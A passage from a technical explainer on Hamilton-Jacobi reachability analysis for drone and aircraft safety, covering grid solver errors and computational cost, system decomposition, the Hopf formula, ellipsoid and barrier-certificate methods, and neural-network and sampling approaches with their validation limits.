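The value of 0.075 at $x=2$ after four steps overstates the vehicle's safety. It implies that the vehicle keeps a margin of 7.5 centimetres for two seconds, but the vehicle hits the cable after 1.7 seconds. One more step lowers the value to $-0.08$, so in this case a longer computation corrects the error.

If the cable's centre instead lies halfway between two grid points, both points are half a metre from it, so $l = 0.2$ at each, and $l$ is larger everywhere else on the grid. The solver only averages these values and takes minimums, so $V$ can never fall below 0.2, however long the horizon. An engineer who stops the solver when the values no longer change would conclude that the vehicle is safe, even though it hits the cable from every starting point upstream. A half-metre grid would put a point inside this cable, but a thinner cable could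 still lie between grid points.

Dissipation can make the computed $V$ too high or too low. It raises $V$ where the graph of $V$ curves upwards, as it does around a round obstacle, and so makes the unsafe set slightly too small. The braking drone's $V = x - v^2/8$ curves downwards in $v$, so dissipation lowers $V$ and makes the unsafe set slightly too large. Refining the grid reduces both errors, but the solver's output on a given grid doesn't show which kind has occurred.

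The usual remedy is to treat states as unsafe when $V$ is below some positive margin. A margin of half a metre would catch the hidden cable, but a margin that provably covers the error in the whole computation is harder to choose. For the simplest schemes, the general theory bounds the error by a constant times the square root of the grid spacing, but engineers rarely know the constant. The largest error in Mitchell's two-vehicle test was about one cell, which suggests a margin of a cell or two, though the test covered only one problem.

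### The cost of the grid

With 100 grid points per variable, a vehicle with three state variables needs $100^3 = 10^6$ stored values, which any laptop can hold. Six variables need $10^{12}$ values, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Fifty aircraft with three variables each have 150 variables in total, which need $10^{300}$ values, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

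These figures understate the memory needed, because a solver also stores slopes and intermediate results. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, timed a four-variable aircraft model at 100 points per variable on a desktop computer. One copy of $V$ takes 0.8 gigabytes, but the computation used 97 gigabytes and took 12.7 hours. With six variables, the grid would have 10,000 times as many points, and the computation would take about 14 years at the same speed.

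Better software speeds up the computation by a constant factor. The standard reference program is Mitchell's ToolboxLS, written in MATLAB. helperOC wraps it and adds functions for reachability and plotting. According to *What is Safety Analysis for Autonomous Systems?*, helperOC is the easiest tool to use but less efficient than the others. BEACLS is a C++ implementation that can run on graphics processors. Among the Python successors, *hj_reachability*, whose development Edward Schmerling led at Stanford, uses JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) reports running times about ten times shorter than other toolboxes. CMU Intent Lab's *Reachability Overview* recommends helperOC and OptimizedDP for grids and treats neural approximations, which a later section covers, as a separate group.

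In its developers' tests, *LevelSetPy* solved the same problems faster than ToolboxLS on an ordinary processor in every experiment. A graphics processor made it much faster still, except on a two-variable problem with the same position-and-speed dynamics as the braking drone. The grid for that problem is too small for the faster computation to make up for the time spent moving data to the graphics processor.

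At 100 grid points per variable, each extra variable multiplies the computation by about 100, so adding one takes two tenfold speed-ups. Mitchell and colleagues called four or five variables slow but feasible in 2005, and Bui, Monckton and Chen put the limit at six or seven in 2025. Faster computers and better code therefore added about two variables in twenty years. A full model of one quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has twelve variables, so researchers have looked for ways to replace a large problem with smaller ones.

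### Splitting a vehicle into parts

Some vehicles split into smaller systems that engineers can solve separately. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, divide the state into three groups of variables, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_c$, whose dynamics have the form

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = f_1(z_1, z_c, u), \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = f_2(z_2, z_c, u), \qquad \frac{dz_c}{dt} = f_c(z_c, u).$$

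The rate of $z_1$ does not depend on $z_2$, and the rate of $z_2$ does not depend on $z_1$. The pairs $(z_1, z_c)$ and $(z_2, z_c)$ are therefore *self-contained subsystems*. They share $z_c$ and the control, but neither pair's evolution depends on the states outside it.

Their simplest example is the *Dubins car*, a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It also serves as a crude model of a fixed-wing drone. With position $(x,y)$, heading $\theta$, speed $v$ and turn rate $\omega$,

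$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \omega.$$

The rates of $x$ and $y$ each depend only on the heading $\theta$. The car's state therefore splits into $(x,\theta)$ and $(y,\theta)$, which turns one three-variable problem into two two-variable problems.

Let the obstacle be the square $|x| \le 0.5$, $|y| \le 0.5$, the speed 1, the maximum turn rate 1 radian per second and the horizon half a second. The car is inside the square when it is inside both the vertical strip $|x| \le 0.5$ and the horizontal strip $|y| \le 0.5$. The solver treats each strip separately and finds the states from which the car ends up inside that strip however it steers. Suppose the car starts at $x = -0.9$ with heading 0, facing the square. In half a second it moves forwards by 0.50 if it goes straight and by 0.48 if it turns as hard as possible, so it always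 ends inside the vertical strip. It can move sideways by at most 0.12. If it starts at $y=0$, it also always ends inside the horizontal strip, so the state is unsafe. If it starts at $y=0.45$, a hard left turn takes it to $y=0.57$, which is outside the square.

The engineer extends each of the two smaller sets into three dimensions by allowing every value of the missing variable. The overlap of the extended sets is exactly the unsafe set of the whole car. The car is outside the square whenever it is outside at least one strip, so any steering that takes it out of the vertical strip also keeps it out of the square, whatever $y$ does. Conversely, any steering that ends outside the square ends outside at least one of the strips.

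The same argument fails when the square is a goal, because the car then has to get into both strips with one steering command. Suppose it starts at $(-0.92, -0.92)$ with a heading of 45 degrees. A hard right turn carries it 0.43 in the $x$ direction, enough to enter the vertical strip, and a hard left turn carries it equally far in the $y$ direction, enough to enter the horizontal strip. But the nearest corner of the square is 0.59 away and the car travels only 0.5, so the overlap of the two sets would wrongly include a state from which the car can't reach the square.

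For systems without disturbances, Chen and colleagues give results on backward reachable sets for two kinds of target. The vehicle enters a box when both subsystems are inside, and it enters a pair of walls when either subsystem is inside.

| Problem | Box | Pair of walls |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the target, shared control | exact | no reconstruction |
| Reaching the target, shared control | no reconstruction | exact |
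| Either problem, separate controls | exact | exact |

Traffic problems are often the unfavourable case, in which a drone must avoid several things with one control. It may be able to avoid either of two neighbours alone but not both at once. A later section on conflicts among three or more aircraft covers these "leaky corners".

The method saves a lot of time where it applies. With 251 grid points per variable, Chen and colleagues needed about 80 minutes to compute the car's unsafe set directly and about 30 seconds to compute it from the two parts. This 160-fold speed-up is close to the 125-fold reduction in grid points, from $251^3$ to $2 \times 251^2$. The two results were indistinguishable when plotted together. The smaller computation may be slightly more accurate, because numerical dissipation increases with the number of variables.

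They then applied the method to two quadrotor models that had been too large to compute directly. One has six variables: horizontal position, height, the speed in each of those directions, tilt and rate of rotation. It splits into two four-variable parts that share tilt and rate of rotation. The other has ten variables and describes a quadrotor near hover, with winds of up to 0.5 metres per second horizontally and 1 vertically. It separates completely into parts with four, four and two variables. At 100 points per variable, this replaces $10^{20}$ values with about $2 \times 10^8$. There is no direct computation to compare these results with, so confidence in them rests on the theorems and on the method's agreement with direct computation for the car.

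The method helps less with pairs of aircraft. In the relative coordinates of the previous section, a turn by the first aircraft makes $x$ depend on $y$ and $y$ depend on $x$, so the system does not split. Using axes fixed to the ground removes this dependence but requires both headings, which makes four variables. Splitting that system gives two three-variable problems, which take no less computation than the original problem in relative coordinates.

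### From sets to tubes

All of this concerns sets, which describe where the vehicle is at one final moment, but safety requires tubes. The overlap of the two subsystems' tubes can be larger than the whole car's tube, because a car may pass through the vertical strip early and the horizontal strip late without ever entering the square. The overlap never leaves out a state that belongs in the car's tube, because any state from which the car must at some moment enter the square is also one from which it must enter both strips.

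Chen and colleagues propose a more precise method, which computes the unsafe set for every horizon up to the required one, reconstructs each set from its parts and combines them all. They prove that the combined set contains no state outside the tube. They also claim that it equals the tube as long as none of the intermediate sets is empty, but this claim is too strong as stated in the 2016 paper.

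A vehicle 5 metres from the centre of a forbidden band 1 metre wide can fly towards the band at any speed between 1 and 2 metres per second but cannot stop or turn. Every flight crosses the band, so the starting state belongs in the tube. At 1 metre per second the vehicle is inside the band from 4.5 to 5.5 seconds after the start, and at 2 metres per second from 2.25 to 2.75 seconds. The two flights are never inside at the same time, so none of the fixed-time sets contains the starting state and the combined set misses it. Making the range of possible speeds a constant state variable satisfies the paper's condition, because every set then contains a state with the speed fixed at 1 metre per second and so is not empty, but the combined set still misses the original state.

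This kind of error is unsafe because it labels an unavoidable violation as avoidable. It does not arise for the braking drone, where full braking is the best response at every horizon. For the Dubins car, Chen and colleagues plot the combined set against the directly computed tube over half a second and report no additional error. In general, though, an engineer who needs a guarantee should use the overlap of the tubes, even though it may be too large. For reaching a goal, the combined set is exact without disturbances and conservative with them, so this error does not affect the ten-variable quadrotor result, which concerns reaching.

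Disturbances also weaken the results for sets when the same wind acts on both parts. Each small computation then uses its own worst-case wind, perhaps a northerly for one and a southerly for the other, which cannot both occur at once. Chen and colleagues prove that the reconstructed set is then conservative. It remains exact if separate disturbances act on the two parts.

### Treating variables as disturbances

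When a vehicle's dynamics do not split into smaller subsystems, an engineer can drop a variable and assume that it always takes the worst value in its range. Mitchell and Tomlin do this to compute *projections* of the reachable set onto spaces with fewer variables. Extending these projections back into the full space and intersecting them gives a set that contains the true reachable set, so the result is conservative for avoidance.

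Dropping a state variable can make the unsafe set much larger. If we remove the braking drone's speed from the state and assume only that it stays below 10 metres per second, the calculation must allow for the drone flying at the wall at 10 metres per second indefinitely, because braking no longer has any effect in the model. With a four-second horizon, every position within 40 metres of the wall counts as unsafe, compared with 12.5 metres in the full calculation, and the distance keeps growing with the horizon.

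Chen, Herbert and Tomlin drop variables more selectively. Their aircraft has four: position $(x,y)$, heading, and a speed between 6 and 12 metres per second. It must reach a square 4 metres wide. They split the variables into ($x$, heading) and ($y$, speed), each with its own control (turning for the first, accelerating for the second). Changes in $x$ also depend on speed, and changes in $y$ on heading, so they treat the variable missing from each part as a disturbance. For each part, they find the starting states from which the control succeeds against every possible history of the missing variable, including the one that actually occurs. Any state in both sets is therefore guaranteed to reach the square, but the overlap leaves out some states that could also reach it.

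With no information about the heading, the aircraft in the ($y$, speed) part could be flying in either direction, so the guarantee is very weak. To strengthen it, the researchers divided the ranges of heading and speed into pieces and repeated the calculation for each combination. Smaller pieces weaken the imaginary disturbance, but they require the real aircraft to stay within one piece for the entire flight. The researchers tried up to 32 pieces for each variable. The best combination, 16 for heading and 2 for speed, gave an approximation that contained only 21.7% of the true set's volume.

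In exchange, computation time fell from 12.7 hours to 50 seconds, plus 36 seconds to assemble the four-variable result, and memory fell from 97 gigabytes to 6.75. At 200 points per variable, the small computations still took under four minutes, but assembling the result took 44 minutes and 120 gigabytes of memory. The researchers therefore recommend computing $V$ only near the states of interest. Losing 78% of the workable starting states is acceptable for a drone that can easily start somewhere else, but in crowded airspace it would mean refusing or delaying many safe flights.

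### An interception game split by height

*Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (Bui, Monckton and Chen, 2025) combines several of these reductions. In its game, an attacking drone tries to reach a protected area, and a defending drone tries to catch it first without hitting an obstacle. Full models of the two quadrotors would have 24 variables in total. The paper keeps six for the defender (position and velocity) and three for the attacker (position), and assumes the attacker can change velocity instantly. This overstates the attacker's agility, which makes the defender's guarantee conservative.

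Nine variables are still too many, so they split the game into a horizontal part with six and a vertical part with three. This works only if the protected area and the obstacles are the same at every height, each drone's horizontal and vertical speed limits are independent, and capture means entering a cylinder around the attacker instead of a sphere.

The defender could still win the two parts at different times, matching the attacker's height at one moment but not at another. To prevent this, the researchers compute the states from which the defender can get close enough and stay there whatever the attacker does. The defender aims for those states in both parts and, once it reaches them in one, stays in them until it reaches them in the other. The researchers prove that the defender wins the full game if it starts in the winning region of both parts and can match the attacker's height before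 the attacker could reach the protected area. The resulting winning region is smaller than the true one. According to the abstract, the decomposition "maintains optimality", but the paper's analysis supports only the guarantee of a win from this smaller region.

Solving the horizontal game over a 22-second horizon took three hours. The grid had about 820 million points, compared with $10^{12}$ for a grid with 100 points per variable, because the researchers used only seven or eight values for each component of the defender's velocity. Neighbouring values are 1.7 to 2 metres per second apart, for a drone with a top speed of 6 metres per second. A grid this coarse makes six variables feasible, but it adds to the numerical error, which the capture proof does not cover.

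The first choice of parameters also failed. The defender was twice as fast as the attacker, but without obstacles it could guarantee staying within 3 metres horizontally for only 2.5 seconds. With obstacles, the set of states it could hold was empty. The researchers made the defender respond faster to commands and cut the attacker's speed from 3 to 2 metres per second, and the method then worked. In a physics simulator, the defender caught the attacker when given perfect information about both drones' states. The capture theorem is an advance for three-dimensional games, but the reported tests of the controller included no real flights.

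### Linear dynamics and the Hopf formula

For some problems a formula can replace the grid entirely. Suppose that the dynamics are linear, $dz/dt = Az + Bu + Cd$, and that $l$ is *convex*, which means that its graph never bulges above a straight line joining two of its points. Distance from a point minus a radius is an example. A convex $l$ is the upper envelope of all the flat planes that lie below it. Linear dynamics keep a plane flat, so each is easy to follow backwards in time. For avoidance at the final time, the *generalized Hopf formula* takes the highest of the resulting planes:

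$$V(\tau,z) = \max_p \left\{\, p\cdot e^{A\tau}z \;-\; l^*(p) \;+\; \int_0^\tau \max_u\min_d\ p\cdot e^{As}(Bu + Cd)\, ds \right\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the length of the horizon, $p$ is the slope of a plane, and $l^*(p) = \max_z\{p\cdot z - l(z)\}$ sets the plane's height so that it just touches $l$. The term $e^{A\tau}z$ is the state the vehicle would reach with no inputs, and the integral adds the effect of the control and the disturbance.

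The braking drone has linear dynamics and $l = x$ is a plane, so there is only one slope to try, 1 in $x$ and 0 in $v$. With no inputs, the drone ends at $x + v\tau$. The brakes and the gust together add $\int_0^\tau (5-1)s\,ds = 2\tau^2$, which gives $V = x + v\tau + 2\tau^2$, the short-horizon formula from the previous section. Its minimum over all horizons is $x - v^2/8$, the drone's settled value function.

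In general, the computer has to search for the best $p$, which has one number for each state variable, at each state it checks. It stores no grid, so its memory use does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The search can get stuck below the true maximum, but in an avoidance problem that only makes the answer more cautious, because any $p$ that gives a positive value proves that the vehicle can be clear of the failure set at that moment.

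The formula is exact for the braking drone because the brakes are always stronger than the gust. Where neither player dominates, it may give a value below the true $V$, since each plane starts below $l$ and stays below $V$. This is conservative for avoidance, but in the corresponding formula for reaching a goal, the same error would add states from which the vehicle can't reach the goal. The linearity condition excludes the Dubins car, whose velocity depends on the cosine and sine of its heading. The convexity condition excludes traffic in general, because the set of states where two given aircraft are too close is convex, but the union of these sets over all pairs among 50 aircraft is not.

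### Reusing an earlier answer

A drone's model or map often changes slightly after $V$ has been computed. *Warm-starting* begins the new calculation from the old $V$ instead of from $l$. The old $V$ enters the calculation only as an extra term in a minimum, which can lower the result but never raise it, so warm-starting is at least as conservative as an ordinary start over the same horizon. If the old $V$ is at or above the new converged $V$ everywhere, the calculation converges to exactly the new $V$. If the old $V$ is too low, the calculation may never reach the correct values. For example, a start from $-1$ everywhere stays at or below $-1$ and classifies every state as unsafe.

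A warm start may save little time, as the previous section's example of a heavy parcel shows. The parcel cut the drone's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, which changes the settled value function from $x - v^2/8$ to $x - v^2/6$. At 10 metres per second, the ordinary start, $l$, is 16.7 metres above the new value, while the warm start, the old $V$, is 4.2 metres above it. Both gaps close completely only when the horizon is long enough for the drone to stop. The ordinary start comes within 10 centimetres of the answer at a horizon of 3.1 seconds and the warm start at 2.8, a saving of less than a tenth. Stopping the calculation early would also be unsafe, because it approaches the right answer from above and so overstates the drone's safety until it settles.

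*Local updates* save more computation when a change affects few states. Suppose a drone detects a crane missing from its map. The solver recomputes $V$ at the grid points near the crane. Whenever a value changes, the solver adds the neighbouring points to a list for recomputation, and it stops when the list is empty. States far from the crane keep their old values. A new obstacle can only lower $V$, so the old $V$ is at or above the new one and the update converges to the correct grid solution. Neither technique reduces the size of the grid, so they only speed up repeats of a computation that was already possible.

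### Simpler shapes

Other methods handle many more variables by restricting the dynamics or the shapes of the sets. For linear systems that move in discrete time steps, a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces, can represent the reachable set exactly. Liu, Manzie and Dower (2024), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Approach to Ellipsoidal Approximations of Reachable Sets*, point out that the number of faces grows with every step until storing them fills the memory. *Zonotopes* are polytopes built by adding line segments together, as a parallelogram is built from two. A computer adds two zonotopes by joining their lists of segments, so each step takes very little computation.

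The storage an ellipsoid needs does not grow over time. Fifty aircraft with three variables each give 150 dimensions, where an ellipsoid's centre and shape take 11,475 numbers to describe and a grid would need $10^{300}$. Liu and colleagues derive their ellipsoids from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They replace the equation with an inequality and prove that any function satisfying it lies entirely above or entirely below the value function, depending on the inequality's direction. They can then construct a union of ellipsoids that lies inside the true reachable set and an intersection of other ellipsoids that contains it. The engineer can make each ellipsoid touch the true boundary along a chosen trajectory. The computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

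Unlike a grid solution, these approximations are constructed to err in a known direction. However, Liu and colleagues' ellipsoids require linear dynamics and a single player, with no disturbance working against the control. If fifty aircraft must all avoid one another, the unsafe set has far too many separate pieces for one ellipsoid to describe well.

*Polynomial barrier certificates* allow nonlinear dynamics if the equations are polynomials. The engineer looks for a polynomial that is negative on the failure set and positive at the starting states. Some control must also be able to keep its value from falling below zero, whatever the disturbance does. A computer can verify that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, and it can search for a suitable certificate at the same time. A polynomial of degree four has 210 coefficients in six variables, 1,001 in ten, and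 about 22.5 million in 150. A valid certificate proves safety for the model, but if the search fails, the vehicle may still be safe in a way that no polynomial of the chosen degree can prove.

Chen and colleagues describe grid-based Hamilton-Jacobi reachability as the least scalable of these approaches, but the best at handling general nonlinear dynamics, controls, disturbances and sets of any shape. Modeling two turning aircraft requires all of these but only three relative state variables, so a grid is still a sensible choice for that problem.

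## Learned safe sets and statistical tests of them

A grid for ten state variables stores about $10^{20}$ values of $V$. A *neural network* is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that computes a value for any state. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) trained a network for the Dubins car with 258,180 parameters, which take up about a megabyte. They kept nearly all its settings for a ten-variable quadrotor.

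However, a network's errors are harder to control than a grid's. Refining a grid reduces its error everywhere, but a network can be accurate at almost every state and badly wrong at a few, and its output doesn't show which. Researchers therefore test the safe set from a trained network by simulating flights from many states.

### Three ways to train without a grid

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a neural network by penalising violations of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The computer draws random states and times, calculates $\min\{D_tV + H,\ l - V\}$ from the network's values and slopes, and adjusts the network's parameters to bring the result closer to zero. The equation provides the training signal, so nobody has to compute correct answers first.

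A network can settle close to one of the equation's false solutions. The earlier example of such a solution was too cautious because a disturbance moved the drone. When the control moves the vehicle, the error goes the other way. Suppose a vehicle flies at 1 metre per second towards an endless wall. It can't slow down, but it can slide sideways at up to 1 metre per second. Let $x$ be the distance to the wall, $y$ the sideways position and $\tau$ the horizon. Sliding sideways doesn't help, so $V = x - \tau$. But the function

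$$W = x - \min\{|y|,\ \tau\}$$

also starts from the right values at $\tau = 0$ and satisfies the equation wherever it has slopes. At $y = 0$ and one metre from the wall, $W$ equals 1 for every horizon, although the vehicle crashes after one second.

$W$ has a sharp ridge along $y=0$. A smooth network would round off the ridge and violate the equation only in a narrow strip, which random samples rarely hit. Jang and Xiao prove more generally that, for problems with a control and no disturbance, a function is never below $V$ if it has the right starting values, has no infinitely steep slopes and satisfies the equation at almost every state. Any error in such a function therefore overstates safety.

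In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the original DeepReach on a model of a drone moving vertically. With the best of the training settings they tried, DeepReach labelled nearly the whole state space safe, but about 81% of those states led to failure.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a network by trial and error, usually in a simulator, so it doesn't need a formula for the dynamics. (A later section covers its use for many aircraft at once.) Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, write out the update that Jaime Fisac, Claire Tomlin and others introduced in 2019. Let $Q(z,u)$ be the estimated worst margin if the vehicle applies control $u$ in state $z$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each simulated step from $z$ to $z'$, training moves $Q(z,u)$ towards

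$$(1-\gamma)\, l(z) \;+\; \gamma\, \min\big\{\, l(z),\ \max_{u'} Q(z',u') \,\big\}.$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the ordinary dynamic programming rule, which has many solutions. Repeated updates can then settle on a wrong one, as a grid calculation can after a warm start that is too low. With $\gamma$ below 1, any two guesses that differ by at most a metre differ by at most $\gamma$ metres after a full update, so repeated updates converge to a single answer.

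That answer only approximates $V$. Suppose a drone has a margin of 3 metres at every step until an unavoidable crash, where the margin falls to $-1$ and stays there. The discounted value $n$ steps before the crash is $3 - 4\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is positive three or more steps before the crash, so the method labels the drone safe when it can't avoid crashing. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the same error occurs only 29 or more steps before the crash. A factor closer to 1 reduces the error, but each update then does less to correct a bad guess.

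*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a different discount, which multiplies a margin $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. This preserves the sign of the margin, so the exact discounted value identifies the right set. But unless $\gamma$ is close to 1, a crash 100 steps ahead has a value very close to zero, and a small error in the network can reverse its sign.

The third approach trains the network partly to match approximate answers. *Model predictive control* simulates many control sequences over a limited horizon and picks the best. In 2025, Zeyuan Feng, Le Qiu and Somil Bansal used it to improve DeepReach. As Lee and colleagues describe the method, it applies model predictive control at a set of training states and adds the mismatch between the resulting answers and the network's output to DeepReach's penalty. When there is no disturbance, the vehicle can achieve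 the margin of the best simulated flight, so the answer may be too low but not too high. In the wall example, every simulated flight of more than a second from one metre away hits the wall, so training on these answers would lower the false ridge. On Lee and colleagues' vertical drone, this version reduced the share of supposedly safe states that led to failure from 81% to 1.4%.

### Four newer methods

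A network's slopes are harder to get right than its values. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids using slopes in training. It assumes, as in the two-aircraft game, that the best command is always at one end of its range. The method computes the next state under each extreme, then picks the extreme that leads to the higher value for each control and the lower value for each disturbance. A second network learns to imitate these choices. This procedure avoids training the pilot, the opponent and the value network against one another at the same time, which reinforcement learning usually has to do and which makes it unstable.

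Training works backwards from the end of the horizon in short windows. The method corrects each window against simulated flights, with extra weight on states that the network labels safe but that turn out to be unsafe in simulation. It then freezes that window's parameters and moves to the one before it.

Feng and colleagues' largest test has 80 state variables. One variable, the "publisher", influences the other 79, and every variable except the publisher has its own control. This system splits into small parts, so the researchers could compute the correct answer. The method wrongly included about 2.1% of the states that can't reach the goal, and the 2025 version of DeepReach did equally well. Conventional reinforcement learning wrongly included about 26%. The test shows that the method can train a network with 80 inputs, but not that it can handle 80 variables that all interact, as the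 positions of aircraft in a traffic conflict do.

Their racing experiment uses an even larger input, a 128-by-128 image of the track around a small car together with its speed, steering and a few other numbers. Once the track is fixed, the car's position, heading and speed determine all 16,384 pixels, so the pixels are not independent variables. The researchers trained on 20 simulated tracks and tested on three others. A deliberately poor controller crashed in about half of its 40-second trials, but a safety filter based on the learned $V$ prevented every crash in 50 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true crash rate is about 6%. A physical car with the filter then completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, averaging about 1 metre per second. Without the filter, it hit something three times in the first lap.

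In a further extension, Tabbara and colleagues study safety filters that use learned representations of camera images and take the safety rule as a sentence in ordinary language.

Lee and colleagues wanted reinforcement learning's unique answer without its discount. They cut the horizon into slices $\Delta$ seconds apart and, with a second, separate step of $\delta$ seconds for the vehicle's motion, solve

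$$V(t,z) = \min\Big\{\, l(z),\ \ (1-\beta)\,V(t+\Delta,\,z) + \beta \max_u V\big(t,\ z+\delta f(z,u)\big) \Big\}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta+\delta}.$$

The slice at $t+\Delta$ is already known. The unknown slice appears on both sides, but $\beta$ is less than 1, so repeated substitution converges to one solution. Lee and colleagues prove that this solution approaches the true $V$ as both steps shrink to zero. The rule also eliminates the false ridge in the wall example. In the second term, the vehicle moves a nonzero distance $\delta$ towards the wall however it steers, so at the top of the ridge the right-hand side is lower than $W$ by $\beta\delta$.

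The proof covers the exact solution of each slice but not the network that approximates it. To make the network's errors more likely to understate safety, the method also estimates each value from a simulated flight and trains on the lower of the two estimates. On the vertical drone, 0.06% of the states labelled safe led to failure.

Jang and Xiao stop requiring the equation to hold exactly. They look for a *subsolution*, a function $W$ that satisfies two inequalities:

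$$W \le l \ \text{ everywhere}, \qquad D_tW + H(z,\nabla W) \ge 0 \ \text{ wherever } W \ge 0.$$

Suppose a vehicle starts in a state where $W$ is positive and always applies the control that raises $W$ most. The second inequality ensures that $W$ never falls during the flight, and the first ensures that the real margin $l$ is at least as large as $W$, so the vehicle never fails. The true $V$ is the highest of all subsolutions on the safe set. Training therefore pushes $W$ as high as possible while penalising violations of the second inequality, and the structure of the network enforces the first almost exactly.

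They also prove that, when the first inequality holds, any overestimate produces violations along the flight that $W$ recommends, and these add up to at least the size of the overestimate. In the wall example with a five-second horizon, the false function gives 1 metre at the ridge, where the true value is $-4$. A vehicle on the ridge violates the inequality by 1 metre per second for five seconds, which adds up to the 5-metre overestimate. Since the violation may affect only a narrow strip, the training searches for the worst violations and trains on them again.

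The same network works for new arrangements of obstacles. The Dubins car can't travel more than 0.6 units within one second, so distant obstacles can't affect its safety in that time. The network reads only the obstacles within a small window around the car, and merges them into larger discs if there are more than six. Training took 5.2 hours. Preparing each new scene then took at most 10 milliseconds, compared with 53 to 248 milliseconds for computing a new grid solution.

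Jang and Xiao compared the network with grid solutions in twelve kinds of scene. In the nine kinds where no window held more than six obstacles, they found no collisions and, within the accuracy of the grid, no unsafe states labelled safe. The network recovered 97% to almost 100% of the true safe set in those nine kinds and 86% to 94% in the three more crowded ones. One cluttered scene had 784 grid points wrongly labelled safe, all in situations that were outside the range of the training data and that a separate check would have flagged. None of these tests included wind or any other disturbance.

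Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026), in *HJ-Gauss*, use random sampling instead of a network. They add a small amount of smoothing to the equation and substitute $\omega = e^{-cV}$, which turns it into the equation for the spread of heat if $c$ is constant. The solution at each state is then an average over random points $y$ around it:

$$V(\tau,z) \approx -\frac1c \log\ \text{average of } e^{-c\,l(y)}, \qquad y \text{ drawn from a normal distribution around } z.$$

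In most problems $c$ depends on the slopes of $V$, so the method computes $c$ from its latest estimate of $V$, holds it fixed while taking the average, and repeats. The memory it needs grows only in proportion to the number of samples times the number of variables. But holding $c$ fixed introduces an error that more samples can't remove.

For two vehicles with three relative variables, Molu and colleagues compared the sampling method's results with those of *LevelSetPy*. The typical relative error ranged from 2% to 13%, but the largest error at any point, averaged over repeated runs, was between 0.7 and 1.35 distance units in games where capture means coming within 1.5 units. The errors are largest near the edge of the unsafe set, where accuracy matters most. The sampling method took about 129 seconds to produce a full three-dimensional picture, compared with 1.3 seconds for the grid. Molu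 and colleagues recommend grids for problems with up to four variables.

### What the results are checked against

A comparison with a grid stops being possible at about seven variables, so the largest tests all rely on something weaker or more specialised.

| Method | Test problem | State variables | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Publisher and followers | 40 and 80 | Solution from splitting the system |
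| Feng and colleagues | Two cars at a bottleneck | 10 | Starting states known to be safe |
| Feng and colleagues | Quadrotor at a gate | 13 | Simulated flights under its own policy |
| Lee and colleagues | Publisher and followers | 40 | Partly analytical solution for the boundary |
| Lee and colleagues | Quadrotor | 13 | Simulated flights under its own controller |
| Jang and Xiao | Quadrotor among spheres | 10 | 1,027 control sequences per state |
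| Molu and colleagues | 14 pursuers and one evader | 45 | None |

Simulated flights under the method's own policy show whether the labels match what that policy achieves, but they can't show that a better policy would fail too. In the gate problem, Feng and colleagues' policy kept the quadrotor safe from 4.8% of random starting states, compared with 2.1% for a carefully tuned sampling-based controller. The true safe set is therefore at least 4.8% of the space, but nobody knows how much larger it is. Lee and colleagues' overlap score for the 13-variable quadrotor has the same limitation, because it compares the network's safe set with the states the network's own controller keeps safe. A weak controller could score well if the network labelled the controller's failures correctly.

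Jang and Xiao's reference for the quadrotor doesn't depend on the network. For each state, they simulate 1,024 random control sequences and three simple manoeuvres for one second, and count the state as safe if any of them avoids every obstacle. A state that passes is certainly safe in the model over that second, but one that fails may also be safe, because a control sequence they didn't try might avoid the obstacles.

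For the 45-variable game, Molu and colleagues report only that the estimate eventually changed by less than 0.1% on average between repetitions. They say this demonstrates "*scalability*, not certified accuracy". An iteration can settle on a wrong answer, for example when its updates have no discount. They also drew positions at random from a square 200 feet wide, where the chance that at least one of the 14 pursuers starts within the capture distance of 1.5 feet is about one in 400. The test therefore includes very few states near the edge of the unsafe set.

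The demonstration with 100,000 starlings divides the birds into flocks, solves a small game for each flock and checks each bird against the result. It does not perform a joint calculation for all the birds. Drone traffic could be divided the same way, but the calculation would miss any conflict that the small games leave out.

### How a small average error can hide a crash

Jang and Xiao's quadrotor experiment shows that a good average can be misleading. They trained a separate DeepReach network for each of two scenes, set in a room 24 metres square with 41 to 59 spheres. Only 0.7% of the states that the networks labelled safe were outside the reference safe set. But when the quadrotor started from states labelled safe and followed the networks' commands, it crashed in 13% of flights.

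The two figures are compatible because the label depends on whether $V$ is positive, while the command depends on the slopes of $V$. For most of the states that led to a crash, there was a control sequence that avoided the spheres, but the network's slopes produced different commands.

A tiny error in $V$ can reverse the sign of its slope. Suppose a network is never wrong by more than 1 centimetre, but its error consists of ripples 10 centimetres apart. The slopes of these ripples can reach 0.63. If the true slope is 0.5, the slope of the network's output has the wrong sign on part of every ripple, and a controller that uses that sign to choose between full left and full right will turn the wrong way there. Feng and colleagues observed severe ripples of this kind in a DeepReach network for the gate problem.

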